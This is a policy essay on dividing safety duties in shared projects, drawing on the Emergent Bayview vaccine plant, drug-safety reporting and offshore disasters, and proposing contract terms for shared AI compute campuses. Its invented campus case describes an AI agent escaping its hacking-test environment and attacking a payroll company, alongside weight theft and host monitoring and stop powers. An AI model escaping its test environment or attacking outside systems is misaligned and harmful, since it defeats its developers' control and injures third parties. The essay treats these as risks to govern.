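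Johnson & Johnson's auditors had therefore identified the weakness seven or eight months before it ruined a batch. The companies at Bayview went ahead despite a written warning, whereas the makers of the 787 battery missed the danger because they trusted a bad assumption.

AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson had reasons to use Emergent's plant despite its problems. In the summer of 2020 nobody had a vaccine, thousands of people were dying every week, and the government had recommended Emergent to both companies. Starting in an imperfect plant and fixing it along the way was a defensible risk, as long as someone actually fixed it. On the day of the contract, an AstraZeneca employee wrote that the FDA thought Emergent unprepared "and yet we will start commercial manufacture [sic] there very soon". By November microbes had spoiled seven AstraZeneca batches, and the company sent its own experts,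 who blamed poor cleaning. Johnson & Johnson's executives agreed that month to start anyway, after their own compliance director had reminded them of "known risks".

Emergent's managers were more candid with each other than with their customers. In June 2020 the head of manufacturing, Sean Kirk, wrote to a colleague that saying the quality systems had room to improve was "a huge understatement". A month later he told AstraZeneca that Emergent was confident in Bayview's "fundamental quality systems".

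Even diligent customers could not inspect everything that might affect their product. AstraZeneca and Emergent's *Master Services Agreement* (2020) barred AstraZeneca's auditors from an area while Emergent was working there for another customer. A clause like this protects each customer's secrets, but it also prevents a customer from inspecting neighbouring work that might contaminate its own production. At Bayview, the trouble began in the passage between the two.

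### What the government knew when it paid

Most of the government's money, about $542 million of the original contract, went to reserving capacity. Emergent received more than $27 million a month whether or not it made anything, and in return it had to keep the plant ready to manufacture to the required standards. Emergent's finance chief told investors in July 2020 that the reservation itself involved "minimal costs".

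Nearly eight weeks before the award, BARDA had found that the plant broke those standards. Robert Kadlec, the senior health official whose office made the award, told investigators that he had not heard about the April findings or the critical audits that followed. Emergent had paid him as a consultant from 2012 to 2015, which made his office's choice look worse. If his account is right, the person in charge of the contract did not know that the plant was unfit, even though others in the government did.

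Democrats ran the investigating committees, and their reports criticize the Trump administration more than the Biden administration, although Biden's FDA let the plant restart in July 2021 despite five remaining concerns. But most of the documents the reports quote are the companies' own emails and audits, which are hard to dismiss.

The government had a contractual remedy from the start because it was paying for the plant to be ready, and its own inspectors had said it was not. It withheld part of the monthly fee, $18.5 million, only after the contamination. By the time it ended the contract in November 2021, it had paid $330 million. It could have terminated for default, but it agreed with Emergent to end the contract without assigning fault, to avoid a long legal fight.

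### What Emergent withheld

In early February 2021, Johnson & Johnson's quality staff asked several times to visit Bayview before an FDA inspection, and Emergent refused. On February 11, about an hour before FDA inspectors began their tour, Emergent employees took yellow "hold" tags, which marked a possible quality problem, off two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Employees put the tags back that evening.

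An outside consultant wrote four days later that, as far as he or she could tell, the purpose was "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers. The consultant was inferring the motive, but the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that several senior managers knew about the removal. When BARDA asked in March how the cross-contamination had happened, another executive suggested a reply that answered none of the questions and promised details later through Johnson & Johnson.

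Emergent denies that it knowingly misled the FDA or its partners. It points out that the FDA and foreign regulators visited its facilities dozens of times, that its customers' staff were often on site daily, and that everyone involved knew the risks of making two viral vaccines in one plant. Emergent does not mention the tags in this reply. Its claim that everyone knew the general risk is largely true, but people could know that risk without knowing which two containers to look at.

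The tags may have made little difference, because the FDA found serious problems on that visit anyway and chose to be lenient. Peter Marks, who led the FDA's vaccine centre, told the committees "Shame on us" for assuming that an experienced company would make these vaccines well.

### After Johnson & Johnson took charge

On April 3, 2021, the government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of the plant, giving it round-the-clock oversight of every production area, including those outside its own suites, and the final say on changes. Eight days later, the government had Emergent permanently stop making AstraZeneca's vaccine there. Those two steps removed the blind spot and the source of the wrong virus.

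The same staff kept working at the plant, with the same habits. On April 6, Johnson & Johnson's observers watched workers cross a line that separated clean from less clean areas, had the area disinfected, and then saw workers cross the line again. The FDA asked Emergent to stop all new production on April 16, and its inspectors found "no assurance" that other batches were free of cross-contamination (*Inspectional Observations*, 2021). Emergent promised a Quality Enhancement Plan in reply.

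Production resumed in August 2021, and by February 2022 the plant had made 15 more batches, none of them usable. Stricter checking may explain some of this, since a customer that watches more closely will reject more. But European Union inspectors found in early 2022 that contamination was still "not under control", and Canada and South Africa also failed the plant. Johnson & Johnson told Emergent in May 2022 that it would end their agreement. One of its senior representatives said the story of the tags had turned a question of capability into one of misconduct.

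Johnson & Johnson knew how to make vaccines and had far more authority over the plant than Anadarko had over the Macondo well, but it still could not fix the plant in ten months. Customers therefore have a reason to insist on this authority before production starts.

### Why a drug company cannot hand over the duty

FDA regulations treat a contract plant as "an extension of the manufacturer's own facility". The drug's owner must have a quality unit, a group with the authority to stop a product, and that unit must approve or reject what the contractor makes. Johnson & Johnson was therefore carrying out a legal duty when it tested the bad batch.

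The contractor has its own duties under drug safety rules. If Emergent skips a cleaning step and Johnson & Johnson releases the vaccine anyway, the FDA can act against both companies. By contrast, American offshore safety regulations largely did not cover the contractors in the Black Elk explosion.

The two companies divide the practical work in a quality agreement, a written document separate from the commercial contract. It sets out who tests raw materials, who investigates problems, who approves process changes and how soon the factory must report a problem. In guidance from 2016, the FDA recommends such agreements but warns that they cannot transfer anyone's legal duty. For example, a company that assigns cleaning to its contractor cannot use that assignment as a defense with the FDA.

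AstraZeneca and Emergent followed this pattern. Their quality agreement overrode the commercial contract on any question of quality, so a cleaning rule took priority over a delivery date. The *Manufacturing Services Agreement* (2020) between Emergent and Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's drug subsidiary, set up regular meetings between the two companies' quality staff. It also required Emergent to obtain for Janssen the right to audit any subcontractor, a right that would have helped the owner of the Olkiluoto reactor.

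Different rules determined who paid. AstraZeneca could claim a replacement or a refund only if a batch failed solely because of Emergent's negligence, misconduct or breach of the manufacturing standards. If AstraZeneca's materials contributed to the failure, the company had to pay for the batch in full. It reported paying more than $21 million for 18 batches it could not use, about $1.2 million each. Johnson & Johnson spent more than $11 million on repairs and extra staff.

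### A named person for every batch

Members of a quality unit can blame one another just as companies can, so European law requires an individual to sign off on each batch of medicine. Every company licensed to make or import medicines in the European Union must have at least one qualified person, usually someone with a degree in pharmacy, chemistry, medicine or biology and two years of practical experience. Before a batch goes on sale, the qualified person must certify in a register that the manufacturer made and checked it in line with the law and the medicine's approval.

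If five factories in three countries work on a vaccine, qualified persons at some of them may confirm their own stage, but one qualified person certifies the finished batch. That person may rely on other people's audits and need not oversee every stage in person. National authorities can suspend a qualified person who neglects the job, so a sales director who wants a doubtful batch released has to persuade someone who must sign for it personally and could lose their career.

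The system has two weaknesses. The company usually pays the qualified person's salary, and the qualified person sees most of the work through records. Someone in Belgium certifying a batch made in Baltimore would depend on the Baltimore plant's records, so a warning left out of them could not affect the decision.

### United States v. Park: guilt without taking part

American law can also hold individuals responsible, but through criminal law, and they are usually at the top of the company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about dirty conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and in early 1972 the FDA wrote to him again. Park asked his staff and learned that the local vice-president was dealing with the problem. In March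 1972 inspectors found that the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents.

Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, arguing that he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions six to three. The government had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. It did not have to show that he took part or meant any harm. An officer can avoid liability by showing that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation.

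The objection is that this punishes people for their job title. Criminal law normally requires a guilty mind, and no president can inspect 16 warehouses. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, thought the jury should at least have had to find that Park was negligent. The objection matters more now than it did when the penalty was $250. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison, and in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences over a salmonella outbreak for two egg company executives, Jack and Peter DeCoster, who said they had not known their eggs were contaminated.

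The Court answered that people who buy food and drugs cannot protect themselves, while those who choose to run such companies can find out what is happening and act. This reasoning fits Park fairly well. He had received two warnings about the same kind of problem, and he conceded at trial that the second showed his system was not working perfectly. Convicting a president who had received no warning and had a sound system would be much harder to justify, but the rule as the Court stated it gives that person little protection beyond a prosecutor's good judgment.

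A parent company that supervises its subsidiary creates evidence of control, as BHP did by auditing the Samarco dam. An officer under *Park* can't avoid this by refusing to read an audit, because the job already gives the officer control. But the rule would not cover everyone in a shared project. An AstraZeneca executive, for example, had no authority over how Emergent handled waste in areas that AstraZeneca could not enter.

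### Fifteen days, and five for a partner

Two companies often sell one drug together. When a patient collapses after taking it, the doctor will call whichever company is named on the box, so the first report of danger may go to the wrong company.

American rules set a deadline for each firm. The company that holds the drug's approval must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the FDA within 15 calendar days of learning about it. A partner whose name is on the label as manufacturer, packer or distributor may send its reports to the approval holder instead of the FDA, but must do so within five calendar days. If the doctor calls the partner on June 1, the approval holder must have the report by June 6 and the FDA by June 21. The approval holder then has 15 days to report any new information it receives about the case. In clinical trials, the sponsor has seven days to report an unexpected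 death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused.

In the European Union, the approval holder must report serious suspected reactions within 15 days and others within 90. Under European guidance, the period starts when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, knows of an identifiable patient, a person reporting the case, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. If a partner keeps a report of a serious reaction for ten days, the approval holder has five left to submit it. Partners therefore sign safety agreements with much shorter deadlines for passing reports to each other, and usually agree that one of them will keep the master database.

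California's AI law also gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, but it has no equivalent of the five-day deadline that the drug rules set for a partner to pass on a report. A host can therefore keep what it knows to itself. The drug rules also set a lower threshold for reporting. A company must pass on a possible side effect even if it does not believe the drug was the cause, so a partner with sales to protect cannot decide by itself whether the drug was responsible.

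## What the cases share, and a structure for AI compute ventures

A safety duty can fail because nobody holds it, because its holder lacks the power or information to perform it, or because its holder cannot pay. Three of the thirteen projects in this table fit none of those descriptions.

| Project | Who had control | Who had the information | Who paid | How the duty failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
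| Stargate, Abilene | Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI, each for its own part | Each for its own part | No known accident | Perhaps nobody holds it: no public document covers the weights as a whole |
| Anthropic at Colossus | SpaceX over the site, Anthropic over Claude | Anthropic about Claude, SpaceX about the building | Turbine lawsuit pending | SpaceX can cut off Claude but cannot see what it does |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Hugging Face, days before OpenAI | California's lawsuit pending | The holder lacked information |
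| Macondo | BP; Transocean could also stop work | BP and Transocean's crew | Mostly BP, then its partners | No partner had a duty to check BP |
| Piper Alpha | Occidental | The valve crew, but not the control room | The owners and insurers | The holder lacked information |
| Valhall | BP | BP; Hess had lost track of its own checks | No accident | The holder lacked information |
| Goliat | Eni | Eni, and later its partner and the regulator | No accident | None of the three: partner and regulator acted late |
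| Black Elk | Black Elk and Wood Group | Nobody had inspected the pipe | Six defendants owed fines, the largest of them bankrupt | The offshore rules did not cover contractors, and Black Elk could not pay |
| Samarco | Samarco, under BHP and Vale | Samarco and BHP's staff | Samarco and its owners; English damages to come | None of the three: BHP had the warnings |
| Fukushima | TEPCO | TEPCO | TEPCO, with government help | The holder could not pay |
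| Olkiluoto 3 | TVO on paper, Areva and subcontractors in practice | The batching plant, months before TVO | No nuclear accident | The holder lacked information |
| Boeing 787 | Boeing | Nobody had run the right test | Boeing had to redesign the battery system | The holder lacked information |
| Bayview | Emergent, later Johnson & Johnson | Emergent, and its customers' auditors | The US government and both customers | None of the three: the customers knew and went ahead |

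The most common failure was a lack of information, and usually someone else in the project had the information the responsible company needed. The valve crew on Piper Alpha knew the pump was unsafe, and the batching plant at Olkiluoto knew it had changed the concrete. The 787 is an exception, because none of the companies had tested the battery under the conditions that mattered.

Naming one responsible company did little to bring in such information, but it greatly sped up the response once the danger was visible, both for the 787 and at Olkiluoto.

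Owners had to pay where a statute made ownership a ground for liability, as Anadarko did after the Macondo oil spill. None of the AI safety laws makes data centre owners liable on that ground.

At Samarco and Bayview, companies had clear warnings but let the work continue, so more information would have helped little. A compute venture also needs rules that require someone to make and defend a decision when a warning arrives.

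Courts and inquiries mostly study failures, so these cases say little about how often shared projects go wrong.

### Where AI differs

Nobody can recall a stolen model, whereas engineers can stop a danger from growing by capping a well or grounding an aircraft. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. A rule that gives the host a day to report the theft would help the thief's next targets, but it would be far too slow to save the weights.

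The harm can also happen far from the site. An oil regulator has authority over the platform and usually over the nearest beach. But if thieves steal model weights from a building in Texas and use them to attack a hospital in Poland, no single regulator has authority over both places, and the hospital may never learn where the weights were stolen.

Some hosts compete with their tenants. Emergent had no COVID-19 vaccine of its own to protect, and the rivals at its Bayview plant were two of its customers. SpaceX, however, trains its own model, Grok, while renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX makes more than half its money from these rentals. That dependence makes SpaceX less likely to cut off a tenant, whether for selfish reasons or good ones.

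The last difference is what hosts can see. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that billing records and basic hardware data would probably let a host tell a large training run from everyday use of a finished model, and measure how much computing it took. The host could not verify what data the developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test, unless it had access to the developer's code and data. So a host might notice that a tenant was training a much larger model than it had announced, but not that the model had started to deceive its testers.

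### What governments have asked of hosts

The idea of giving hosts safety duties is a few years old, and the United States has adopted part of it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrowed the idea from banking. It proposed that hosts verify the identity of customers who buy more than a certain amount of computing, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Hosts can already measure how much each customer buys, because they bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. Egan and Heim also argued that this approach is more flexible than export controls, because a host can switch off a rented chip at any time, while a government cannot call back a chip once it has allowed the export.

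Heim and several co-authors widened the proposal in 2024. They wanted hosts to secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers were doing and, in some cases, enforce the rules by refusing service. They compared hosts to airlines, which check passengers' identities and can deny boarding.

The federal government had started to act on this. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs. It rested partly on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which his successor repealed. In January 2025 the department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that this rule tied larger chip exports to security standards in most countries and restricted the export of model weights for the first time. Four months later the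 new administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

The identity checks survived in another form. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) finds that the administration has applied many of the same requirements through individual licences and deals with particular countries, as it did for G42 in Abu Dhabi. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires certain buyers of chips in China to screen remote users.

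A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of a standard measure of chip performance, or about 760 H100s. The rule also covers later changes of use, and data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The same rule formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

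The United States has therefore kept the part of the proposal about the customer's identity and dropped much of the part about the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round export restrictions. A host in Malaysia now has good reason to find out whether its customer has a Chinese parent company, but the rule does not require it to notice if somebody is stealing an American customer's model.

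Proposals for joint incident response have come mainly from insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers respond to AI incidents as they do to hacking attacks, when the victim calls a 24-hour hotline and the insurer sends lawyers and investigators it has already approved. An AI incident would also need engineers who can isolate a misbehaving system or return it to a safe state, and few such teams exist yet. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance and stands to gain from the plan, but arranging responders in advance is still a good idea because it avoids negotiating fees during an emergency.

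### A structure in seven parts

The contracts should name one company as responsible for each kind of safety. The host would be responsible for the site and its workers. Each developer would be responsible for its own weights, training and testing, and for misuse by its customers. Similarly, Britain names a duty holder for each offshore installation, and Boeing held the approval for the whole 787.

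The named company should have to show beforehand that it can do the job, as European offshore law requires of oil companies. It also needs to know what it is relying on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that developers give their customers a "component safety case", a document setting out what a model can safely do and under what conditions. Suppliers of car and railway parts already provide something similar. A host could give its tenants a similar document, stating, for example, that its encryption protects a model only if nobody has tampered with the server. Then somebody should try to steal a dummy model from the working site, because separate audits could miss a shared mistake like the one about the 787's battery.

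Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft funded, object to putting the whole burden on one company in an AI supply chain. They would leave the main responsibility with the regulated company but also hold others responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Naming one responsible company is compatible with this view if it doesn't release the others. The partners also cannot use a contract to escape a statute. They can allocate tasks, information rights and liability among themselves, but they cannot change the role that the AI Act gives each of them (*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, 2026).

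**A duty to check.** Every co-owner and developer should have to check the host and act on what it finds, as Norway requires of partners in an oil licence. A contract can create this duty, but only a legislature could stop courts from treating the checks as evidence of control, as happened to BHP.

**Notices with deadlines.** The host and the affected developer should tell each other about a suspected theft or escape within an hour. Within a day, they should tell the insurer, the authorities and everyone who shares the affected systems. Both deadlines should run from the first suspicion, as reporting deadlines do for side effects of drugs. At Bayview, AstraZeneca waited three weeks for such a notice.

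**A power to stop.** Transocean's crew could have shut the Macondo well without BP's permission, and a host needs a similar power that it cannot use to hurt a competitor. The contract could let it cut a tenant's network connection, or pause the machines, for up to 24 hours if it sees one of a few listed signs:

- a large outgoing transfer that the developer had not scheduled;
- traffic that is attacking somebody outside;
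- a request from the developer, or an order from an authority.

An independent evaluator, chosen in advance, would have to agree to a longer stop. The owners of Samarco had a similar arrangement for technical disputes. For six months, the host would not be allowed to use the freed chips for its own models.

How much rent Anthropic owes during a stop also matters. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $100 million a day. If Anthropic owed nothing during a stop, SpaceX would lose that much for each day it kept the machines off, while if Anthropic owed the full rent, it would be paying for machines that a competitor had switched off. Splitting the rent equally would give both companies a reason to be careful. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX and Anthropic have changed their exit terms before, so terms of this kind are open to negotiation.

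**Money beyond the project company.** Victims need insurance or guarantees that pay even if the responsible company is bankrupt, as rocket launch insurance does. Getting enough cover is difficult. Carrier Management (2025) relays a newspaper report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one source thought the figure was much lower. The head of cyber risk at Aon, an insurance broker, said that insurers didn't have enough capacity for companies that provide models.

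Insurers can cover more than this in other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that the largest single policies, such as those for airlines, are in the low billions of dollars, and that no company can buy more than $20 billion of coverage in total. It also says that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. An insurer might use either exclusion to refuse a claim if a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it to shut down hospitals. The law firm Fenwick describes insurers writing more explicit AI exclusions in 2026, so a venture would have to negotiate the policy's wording as well as the amount of coverage.

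Guarantees from banks or large shareholders could fill the gap. AI developers could also form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, as nuclear operators have done. Trout and his co-authors also consider catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. This makes the cover reliable but expensive. OpenAI has reportedly considered a captive, an insurer that belongs to the company it insures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a law requiring insurance should not accept a pure captive. A developer that insures itself has no outside insurer to assess its security.

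**Limits on indemnities.** A company should have to bear the cost of its own gross negligence. At Macondo, BP's indemnities would have covered even gross negligence. The contract should also define the term, because BP and the government disputed its meaning. Such disputes take years, so the insurer and guarantors should pay the victims first and resolve their disagreements with each other later.

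**A named officer.** The host and each developer should name a senior person who can stop work and whom the company cannot dismiss for doing so. The closest models are the qualified person who certifies medicines in Europe and the executives whom American courts can convict under the *Park* rule. A private contract can't create criminal liability, but it can make warnings harder to ignore. An officer who decides to continue work after a written warning should have to sign the reasons and send them to the partners and the insurer within three days. Under this rule, someone at BHP would have had to explain in writing why raising the Samarco dam was still safe with a beach of 130 metres when the design called for 200.

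### An invented campus

An owner has buildings worth $2 billion and owes a lender $1.6 billion secured by them. A host rents the buildings and fills them with chips. Two rival developers, Alder and Birch, train models in separate halls but share the host's guards and network staff. Alder has $1.2 billion it could use to pay claims.

The companies adopt the seven-part structure. They buy one $500 million insurance policy that covers all of them. The host gives a $1 billion guarantee for thefts from the site, and a large shareholder of each developer guarantees $1.5 billion. The policy and guarantees pay whether or not anyone was careless. Any claim a guarantor then has against the developer ranks behind the victims' claims, which avoids the problem with Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio.

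*Stolen weights.* At 2:10 a.m. the host's monitoring system flags a large unscheduled transfer out of Alder's hall. The technician on duty immediately blocks it, then calls Alder. Calling first could give the thieves time to finish, since copying the model takes only 27 minutes. Alder confirms that it didn't order the transfer, revokes the access keys and looks for other copies. The thieves had already sent out a full copy the previous night, too slowly to trigger an alert.

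Within a day, the host and Alder tell Birch how the intruder got in, because Birch's hall may have the same weakness, but nothing about Alder's model. The owner, the insurer and the authorities also receive notice, though California's law may not require it yet because nobody has been hurt. The lender learns that there was an incident and a short stop. Under the loan agreement, a safety stop is not a default, so the host did not have to weigh the block against the risk of losing the building.

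A month later the thieves use the model against hospitals and banks, which lose $3 billion.

In another year, Alder runs a new model as an agent to test how well it can hack. Alder has told the host when the test will run and in which hall, but not what it involves. The agent escapes from the test environment and attacks a payroll company. The company traces the traffic to one of the host's IP addresses and calls the campus's emergency number. The host looks up which hall uses the address and calls Alder, which ends the test. If nobody at Alder answered within 15 minutes, the host would cut the hall's outgoing connection.

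This works only if the attack comes directly from the campus. If the agent had first taken over computers elsewhere, the payroll company would see those computers' addresses, and Alder would have to find the escape in its own records. OpenAI took days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own tests. Alder should therefore check its logs during the test, and both companies should preserve them afterwards. Within a day, they tell the payroll company which model attacked it and notify the authorities and the insurer. They tell Birch only if the agent reached systems that the two developers share.

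The payroll company and its customers also lose $3 billion. The table compares the two events, assuming that without the structure the victims could prove fault only against Alder.

| Amounts in $ billion | Either event, without the structure | Stolen weights | Test agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint insurance policy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alder's guarantor | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alder itself | 1.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
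| Host | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Owner, Birch and lender | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Victims' unpaid losses | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

The host pays for the theft so that it has a reason to guard the doors and the network. If the host was grossly negligent, Alder's guarantor and the insurer can recover what they paid from it. The host owes nothing in the test agent case unless it left the connection open after the warning.

Alder's guarantor does badly in both events. After the test, Alder has only $200 million left to repay it, so the guarantor loses at least $1.3 billion. A shareholder facing that possibility would want to know in detail how Alder isolates its tests. That interest is useful because the guarantor may be the only investor with enough influence to insist on changes.

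The structure does not solve the problem of proof. The hospitals would still have to show that the attackers used Alder's stolen model.

### Objections

An investment fund or a lender may have nobody who can judge a server's encryption. The partners on a campus could share one inspector, who would report to all of them and whom the host could not choose or dismiss. This would be cheaper than five separate audits, but all the partners would be exposed to any flaw the inspector missed. It would therefore be sensible to have a second team test the security every year or so by attempting a theft.

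A more troubling objection is that hosts could become private censors. The 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues includes, among its examples of enforcement, disabling AI systems whose activity is "undesirable". Few developers would want Elon Musk to decide what that means. A host with this power could shut out a model because of its political answers or because an important customer disliked it. The campus rules avoid this by letting the host act only on signs such as attack traffic, which do not depend on what a model says, and by leaving decisions about longer stops to an evaluator. But a host could still pressure a developer by hinting that it may not renew the lease, especially if the developer has nowhere else to go.

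Rivals that exchange information may also break competition law. In 2023, Egan and Heim asked the US government for guidance on what information about risks cloud companies could share under antitrust law. On the campus, Birch learns how an intruder entered the building, which is less risky to share because it has little to do with prices or research plans. The companies can reduce the risk further by sending notices through the host or the evaluator and limiting them to a fixed list of facts. An agreement between Alder and Birch to pause their training together would be much harder to defend than a host's decision to disconnect one of them for a day.

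Secrecy is a separate problem, because even a brief notice may reveal something valuable. If Alder reports a test at an unusual hour in its largest hall, the host learns that a new model is nearly ready, and could use that information if it trains its own models. Alder could instead send the notice to an employee of the evaluator on the site, who would tell the host's technicians only if they asked about strange traffic. "Confidential computing" uses hardware to protect data even while a chip processes it. With further research, it might let a developer prove that it had run a safety test without showing the host its model.

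Finally, investors might leave. If a bank charged 2 percent a year for Alder's guarantee, the guarantee would cost $30 million a year. A developer that pays $3 billion a year in rent could easily afford that extra 1 percent, but a start-up with good safety researchers and little revenue might not be able to. The oil industry faced the same trade-off after Macondo. A smaller guarantee for smaller models would help, provided the limit depended on how dangerous the model was and not just on the size of the company.

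Insurance could also make investors leave all at once. After September 11, 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Borrowers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which stopped major construction projects and grounded aircraft, as Trout and colleagues recount. The US government eventually shared the risk. If every data centre loan required cover for stolen weights, one large theft could lead insurers to withdraw that cover and put dozens of borrowers in default within months, including those with excellent security. Loans should give borrowers time to replace lost cover. Governments would be wise to decide before such a theft whether they will provide cover themselves, and what security they will demand in return.
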